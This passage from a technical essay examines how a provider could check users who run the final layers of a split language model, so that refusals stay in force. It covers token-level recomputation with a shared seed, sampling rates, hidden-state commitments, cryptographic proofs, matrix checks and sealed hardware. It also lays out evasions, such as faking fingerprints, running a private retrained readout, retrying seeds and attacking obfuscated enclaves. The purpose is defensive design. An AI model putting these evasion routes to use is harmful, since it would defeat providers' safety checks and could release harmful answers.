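where $\ell_i$ is the model's score for the token, $g_i$ is the noise and $T$ is the temperature, which sets how much the noise matters. The program picks the token with the highest $z_i$. The checker recomputes these values, finds its own top token $\hat t$, and measures how far the reported token $t^*$ falls short:

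$$\delta = z_{\hat t} - z_{t^*}.$$

If the tokens match, $\delta$ is zero. It is small when rounding changed the choice between nearly tied tokens, and large when the official layers would rarely have picked the reported token. Token-DiFR caps extreme values of $\delta$, averages it over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. With a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization, which rounds a model's weights heavily to save memory, with an AUROC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. A subtler change, rounding the stored keys and values to 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

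They didn't test a model that had lost its refusals. Such a model would probably differ sharply from the official one at the start of an answer, where the official model refuses and the other complies, and perhaps much less after that. The nearest test used a simulated bug that picked a random high-scoring token 1% of the time. On one model, the average of $\delta$ missed the mildest version of this bug, but measures that gave more weight to rare, large deviations caught it. A provider looking for lost refusals should probably use one of those measures.

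The provider would have to choose the seed, because a user who could choose it might try one seed after another until the official layers gave the answer they wanted.

### How many steps to check

A provider that reran the upper layers for every token would be running the whole model, so it might as well serve the model normally. It could avoid most of the extra work by rerunning them for only a random sample of tokens.

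Suppose the provider checks each step with probability $p$, and the user alters $m$ steps. The chance that it checks at least one altered step is

$$1 - (1-p)^m.$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $m = 300$, this is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%.

| Altered steps | 1% of steps checked | 5% checked | 10% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 88% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

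*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), which concerns tampering with published model files, gives the general rule that the number of checks must grow in proportion to $N/m$ to keep the same chance of detecting $m$ altered units among $N$. The provider therefore needs about 300 checks if a user alters 300 of 30,000 steps, and about 3,000 if the user alters 30.

These figures are too favourable to the provider because a checked step doesn't always reveal the change. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 95% of tokens often still matched after minor changes to a model. If only 5% of the altered steps look wrong, the 95% chance of detection in the example falls to 14%. Honest users also produce mismatches, perhaps as many as six in 300 checks, so the provider has to judge the size of the deviations rather than close an account over one mismatched token.

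Picking single steps is also awkward in practice, because to check one token the provider has to run the upper layers over all the tokens before it, which attention uses. Picking whole conversations would be more natural, but if the provider checks 1% of them, a user who misbehaves in just one has a 99% chance of escaping detection, however many steps they alter.

### Committing to hidden states

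Another way to check the user is to compare hidden states instead of tokens. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model on answers generated by outside contributors' untrusted machines. Its checking method, TOPLOC, had each machine record a compact fingerprint of the model's final hidden states every 32 tokens. The fingerprints act as commitments, meaning a contributor can't change them later to fit a different computation. A trusted validator recomputed the hidden states and checked them against the fingerprints.

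Making the commitments slowed generation by only about 1%, and validators could work up to 100 times faster than contributors. Validators didn't have to check every batch, because contributors couldn't tell which batches would be checked and faced a penalty if caught cheating. A provider could likewise deter users from cheating by threatening to close their accounts.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that such fingerprints show only that the hidden states match the text. Someone could write any text, run the official model on it afterwards and commit to the result. INTELLECT-2 partly guards against this by separately checking how likely the chosen tokens were.

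The weakness matters more when the provider is checking the user. A company that secretly serves a cheaper model gains nothing by faking the fingerprints, because it would have to run the expensive model as well. But a user who wants a harmful answer can fake them by running four extra layers, which takes very little computation.

### What the user can still do in private

No check on reported tokens or committed states can rule out a second, private readout. The user can run the official layers and report their results truthfully, while also running retrained layers on the same hidden states.

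The check still restricts a user who runs private layers alongside the official ones. The provider's layers continue from the reported text, so if the official layers start a refusal, the private layers receive hidden states for the request and the refusal. They don't receive hidden states for the harmful answer they would need to continue. The user might still extract something short, such as a yes or a number. Nobody seems to have measured how much more the user could extract.

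In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) measured how much a shared seed limits an attacker who smuggles a model's weights out of a hacked server by hiding them in ordinary replies. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, checking tokens against the seed cut the information the attacker could hide to less than 0.5%, which would slow the theft more than 200-fold. A user of a split model would have similarly little freedom to steer the text they report.

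However, the seed constrains only the text that the model generates. Users write their own prompts, which could include words that the official layers would not have produced. The provider would have to rely on its input filters and probes to catch those.

If users may fine-tune their layers, the provider can no longer check their tokens against the official copy, so users would have to register each variant. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) extends checking by recomputation to fine-tuned models. It uses recorded hashes (short fingerprints of data) to show that nobody has altered the records, and a numerical tolerance to allow for rounding. The provider could also test each variant for refusals before approving it. But registration would give the provider the layers that some users had changed to keep their answers private from it.

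In the head-body-tail split, the provider doesn't receive the tokens, but it could pick conversations afterwards and ask users to disclose them. If it knew the user's first layers, it could run the disclosed text through them and compare the results with the hidden states it had received. Users would lose their privacy only in the conversations the provider picked, though they couldn't know in advance which those would be. To store less data for these checks, the provider could use Activation-DiFR, another method from Karvonen and colleagues, which compresses each hidden state to a few numbers with a shared random matrix. It detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens.

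### Proving the computation

A cryptographic proof lets someone check that a computation gave a certain result without repeating the computation. In the usual application, described in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), a company commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it.

These proofs have become much faster to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system, zkLLM, that took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving a run of Qwen2.5-32B over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics card, for 6.4 cents. It also reports that proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Anthropic's FlashProve has an overhead of 70 to 95 times, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec,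 2026).

For a split model, it matters a lot whether the proof covers the choice of tokens. Sable's proof covers this, including random draws from an agreed seed and the decision to stop. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check sampling, and each of its proofs covers one token by default.

Sable requires exact whole-number arithmetic, so both parties would have to use an integer version of the model. This version's top-scoring token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions. The user would need to prove only their own layers. If proving time is spread evenly over Qwen's 64 layers, proving four of them would take about six seconds for 4,096 tokens on a card with 96 gigabytes of memory, which few users own.

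For official layers, a proof takes a lot of work and only spares the provider a small computation it could do itself. Proofs make more sense for private variants, which the provider can't rerun. A user could commit to their modified layers once, then prove that each answer came from them. The proof would have to be zero-knowledge, meaning it reveals nothing except that the statement is true. FlashProve's proofs hide the weights, but Sable's don't, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of Sable's proofs would reveal the weights completely.

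*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a method between a proof and a spot check. The party running the model commits to a record of every intermediate value, then reveals the values along one path through the network. Committing to a run of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. The verifier sees only a small part of the computation, so small changes elsewhere can go undetected, as they can when the verifier checks only a sample of steps.

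### Proving that a defence ran

*ZORRO* comes closer to the case of an untrusted user because its proofs come from the clients in split learning, who take turns training the first and last layers. Each client receives the three most recent versions of those layers and trains a fourth. The client then scores each version's risk from the frequency pattern of its weight changes, drops the riskiest, and recommends the safest to the next client.

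The client then has to prove three things to the server and the next client:

- The weights it scored match hashes that are already on record.
- It calculated the scores correctly.
- It identified the highest and lowest scores correctly.

The server never sees the weights. The proof system is *sound*, meaning a client who skips or falsifies a step has a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes. A failed proof also identifies the client responsible.

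On one set of images, the defence reduced a backdoor's success rate from 93.3% to 4.5%. Proving took less than 10 seconds for a million parameters, and the data sent stayed below 200 megabytes for up to ten million. The networks in these tests classified images or tables, and the largest client share had about 419,000 parameters, compared with about a billion in the user's share of the 32-layer example.

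The proof establishes that the client ran the filter but doesn't establish that the filter works. A test for backdoors may not detect that a model has stopped refusing, so a provider would need a different test, such as running the layers on a fixed set of harmful prompts and proving the results. Even then, the user could prove that one set of layers is safe and privately run another. This substitution matters less in ZORRO's setting, where the aim is to protect the other clients, because only the filtered layers reach them.

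### Checking every multiplication

Microsoft's *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) splits each chosen weight matrix between a trusted machine and an untrusted one, instead of splitting the model at a single layer. Its purpose is to prevent theft of the weights, not to enforce a safety policy. It writes each matrix as a sum, $W = W_C + W_D$. The trusted machine keeps $W_C$, a small part that holds most of the matrix's value, and the untrusted machine does most of the computation, using $W_D$.

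Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025), in *SLIP-SEC*, give the protocol and its proofs. Each layer with input $a$ takes three steps:

1. The trusted machine adds a random vector $r$ to the input and sends $\tilde a = a + r$.
2. The untrusted machine returns $y$, which should equal $W_D \tilde a$.
3. The trusted machine subtracts $W_D r$, which it computed in advance, adds $W_C a$, and applies the layer's nonlinear function.

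To catch wrong answers, the trusted machine also prepares a secret random matrix $Z$ with $k$ rows and stores $V = Z W_D$. It accepts $y$ only if

$$Z y = V \tilde a.$$

Suppose $y$ is wrong by some nonzero vector $d$. The test then passes only if $Zd = 0$. All the arithmetic takes place in a finite field $F$, a number system with $|F|$ elements, and the product of a random row with $d$ is equally likely to be any of them. One row therefore misses the error with probability $1/|F|$, and $k$ independent rows miss it with probability $1/|F|^k$. Over $L$ layers, the chance of accepting a wrong result is at most

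$$\frac{L}{|F|^k}.$$

With 32 layers, two rows and a field of about $2^{31}$ elements, the chance that a wrong computation passes the check is roughly $7 \times 10^{-18}$. The same shortcut, which Freivalds published in 1977, made part of ZORRO's proofs about a hundred times faster.

This guarantee is much stronger than the one from sampling because it covers every multiplication the untrusted machine does. Jain and colleagues prove it for networks of simple fully connected layers and say the protocol applies to any layer with a linear step followed by a nonlinear one.

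The random vector also helps enforce a safety policy. After the first layer, everything the untrusted machine receives looks like noise, so a user would have no hidden states to feed into a private readout. But the user would no longer really be running the final layers, because the provider would finish each layer and the user's machine would only do multiplications. Every divided layer also needs at least one exchange between the machines. At the 85-millisecond delay in Cunningham's prototype, dividing four layers would add about a third of a second per token.

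### Sealing the upper layers in hardware

A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that isolates code and data even from the machine's owner. SOLID seals a model's bottom layers in such an environment to prevent theft, but a provider enforcing a policy would seal the top layers, which produce the answer.

The provider would first need evidence that the sealed area is running the right software, which it can get through *remote attestation*. The chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The provider checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved version. If both are correct, the provider encrypts the hidden states so that only the sealed software can read them. Anthropic has described a similar scheme for protecting customers' data, which would be readable only on servers shown to be trustworthy.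 In a split model, the provider would need to verify the user's machine instead.

If the hardware is secure, sealing solves the problems that remain with checking. The provider sends usable hidden states only to the official layers, so the user has to run those layers. The user can't run a private readout because they never see the hidden states. The sealed software can also withhold the answer until an output filter approves it, which restores output filtering, the safeguard that splitting the model otherwise weakens most.

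Hardware limits make it difficult to seal the user's computation. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, note that the sealed areas of common processors have limited memory and are far too slow to run a whole language model. The four upper layers and the output matrix in the 32-layer example take up about 2 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, not counting stored keys and values. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell graphics cards support sealed computation at a larger scale, but most users don't have one.

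Some designs save memory and time by keeping only light operations in the sealed area and sending disguised weights to an ordinary processor for the heavy multiplications. Zhou and colleagues found that several leading designs of this kind share a weakness that lets the device's owner build a close copy of the protected model. The ordinary processor also receives the inputs to the layers it computes in readable form, so a user could read the hidden states that sealing is supposed to hide.

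Even when everything stays inside the sealed area, it is a problem that the user owns the machine. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* quotes Nvidia's documentation for its H100 card, which excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from the card's protection. That may be acceptable in a guarded data centre, but here the likely attacker has the card at home and can take as long as they like.

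Sealing restores enforcement by preventing users from changing their layers, reading the hidden states or choosing their own tokens. Those abilities were the main differences between a split model and an ordinary service. Users could keep some freedom if the sealed software accepted modified layers after testing that the model still refused the requests it should. The provider would not have to see the modified weights.

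Users could also keep their privacy. In the head-body-tail split, the sealed area could hold the first layers as well as the last, run text filters on the prompt and the answer, and send the provider only a verdict. The provider could then enforce its policy without reading the conversation, if users trusted the sealed software as much as the provider did.
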